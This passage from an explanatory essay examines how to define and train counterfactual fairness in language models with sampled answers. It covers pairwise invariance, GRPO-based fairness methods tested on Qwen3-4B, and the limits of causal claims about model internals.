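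For applications where stability is useful, Beckers proposes adding it directly by excluding the answers that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This avoids choosing a noise distribution, but it can misstate how often the model gives an answer. In the example where the probabilities of A and B change from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%, the 60 As out of 100 answers would stay As and 70% of the 40 Bs would become As. That makes 88 As, although the model answers A to the second prompt only 70% of the time. An auditor who wants to compare approval rates should therefore not use this version.

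### A definition that suits random answers

If the draws are pure chance, the strict definition of counterfactual invariance is too demanding. A model that ignored every application and tossed a coin would have an agreement rate of 50%, although the applicant's gender could not affect it. A better requirement for sampled text is

P(answer | x) = P(answer | x′)

for every prompt x and every version x′ that the same person might have written with a different attribute. For any given pair of prompts, an auditor can test this by running the model many times on each, and the result does not depend on how the draws are paired. The remaining unknown is which prompts form a pair.

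The equation has to hold for each pair separately. Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee this when answers are random, because it can average over several possible counterfactual texts. Suppose the model approves a woman's application half of the time. Had she been a man, she would have been equally likely to write a version it approves 90% of the time or one it approves 10% of the time. The average is one half, so the model counts as counterfactually fair, even though either version would have changed her chance of approval.

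### Training for similar answers

Demir and colleagues use a looser version of this requirement for open-ended answers. The wording may differ, as long as the two prompts lead to similar distributions of recommendations, assumptions and tone.

Each of the 2,582 pairs of prompts compares Black with white or female with male. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer. In 379 pairs it should, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, it is acceptable whether or not the difference affects the answer. Language models wrote the pairs and assigned these labels, following a policy developed with experts.

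The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This made the answers more helpful in general but widened the differences between groups. Of the five training methods in the study, GRPO produced the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions and the lowest scores for even-handedness in open-ended answers.

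The reward model was part of the cause. The researchers gave it identical answers and changed only the group mentioned in the prompt. Scores were on average 0.24 points higher for white prompts than for Black ones, and 0.24 points higher for male prompts than for female ones. A constant bonus has no effect on GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the bonus for a white prompt was 0.33 points when the answer had been written for a white prompt and only 0.15 when it had been written for a Black one. The reward model therefore favoured answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and training reinforced the tailoring.

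The other four training methods compare the two prompts in a pair:

- Response matching penalises differences between the next-token probabilities that the two prompts give after the same partial answer.
- Reward symmetrisation scores each answer under both prompts, with words such as "he" and "she" swapped where necessary, and uses the average.
- Reward expectation matching penalises the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts.
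- Transformed reward expectation matching does the same, but first swaps the demographic words so that it can score both sets of answers under the same prompt.

Response matching worked well on yes-or-no decisions but much less well on open-ended answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, one model trained this way gave a white user general advice and told a Black user to look for Black-led institutions and mentors. The next-token probabilities for the two prompts were very close, but small differences add up over a long answer. If two answers had a 99% chance of matching at each token, they would have less than a 1% chance of matching for 500 tokens in a row.

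Reward symmetrisation has a different weakness. It averages an answer's rewards under the two prompts, so an answer that scores 10 under one and 2 under the other beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Plain expectation matching depends on comparing rewards across prompts, but reward models learn only to rank answers to the same prompt, so a score of 5 may not mean the same thing for both prompts.

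The transformed version avoids this problem, and it received the highest scores for open-ended answers. With this version, the reward model scored answers written for a group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than answers written for the other group with the words swapped. This difference was smaller than with ordinary GRPO for all four groups, and general answer quality remained similar. But none of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. When the training data also included prompts where the group should matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended as large as with ordinary GRPO.

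These results support the claim that the best method keeps the average quality of answers closer together for prompts that differ in one stated word or phrase. This is weaker than the claim that the distributions of behaviour are similar, because two sets of answers can have the same average quality but vary by different amounts. The gap in yes-or-no decisions is also an average, so opposite biases in different scenarios can cancel out.

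Three language models scored the open-ended answers. Each saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other version. After correcting for chance, their agreement on these pairs was only fair (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers made the pairs by editing the prompts, so the results concern only the direct effect of mentioning a group.

### Claims about a model's internals

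Some researchers look for invariance inside the network instead, for instance by finding the activations that represent gender and removing them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such work often claims more than its evidence supports. They use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Seeing: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
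- Doing: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- Imagining: the model complied with this harmful request, but would have refused if certain activations had been different.

Most experiments provide evidence at the first two levels. Joshi and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims about a model's internals "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". An experiment can set activations to new values, but in their view it lacks the structural model needed to determine what else should stay fixed.

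Some counterfactual questions about a network seem answerable because, unlike a human critic, it can run again from exactly the same state. At a temperature of zero, a researcher can repeat the same request, change one activation and see whether the answer changes. The network's own computations then serve as the structural model. With sampling, the researcher must also either decide how to pair the random draws between runs or compare probabilities instead of single answers.

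Their warning is more convincing when the claim is about a concept such as gender, because a change to the activations may also alter other things. Ravfogel and colleagues found such side effects in a version of GPT2-XL edited to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They regenerated 75 texts about the museum with the edited model and the original noise. Only 55% of the new texts placed the Louvre in Rome, and unrelated details often changed too. In one, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. If removing "gender" also changes the professions in a model's biographies, the experiment does not isolate the effect of gender.

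Joshi and colleagues also distinguish between what is sufficient and what is necessary. If changing one group of activations makes a model treat men and women differently, that group is sufficient to produce the difference. But the model may also produce it in other ways, so removing the group would not guarantee equal treatment.

A review of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This is a rough estimate because a language model made the initial classifications, and many of them depended on how to interpret words such as "encodes", which some authors may use without meaning to make a causal claim.
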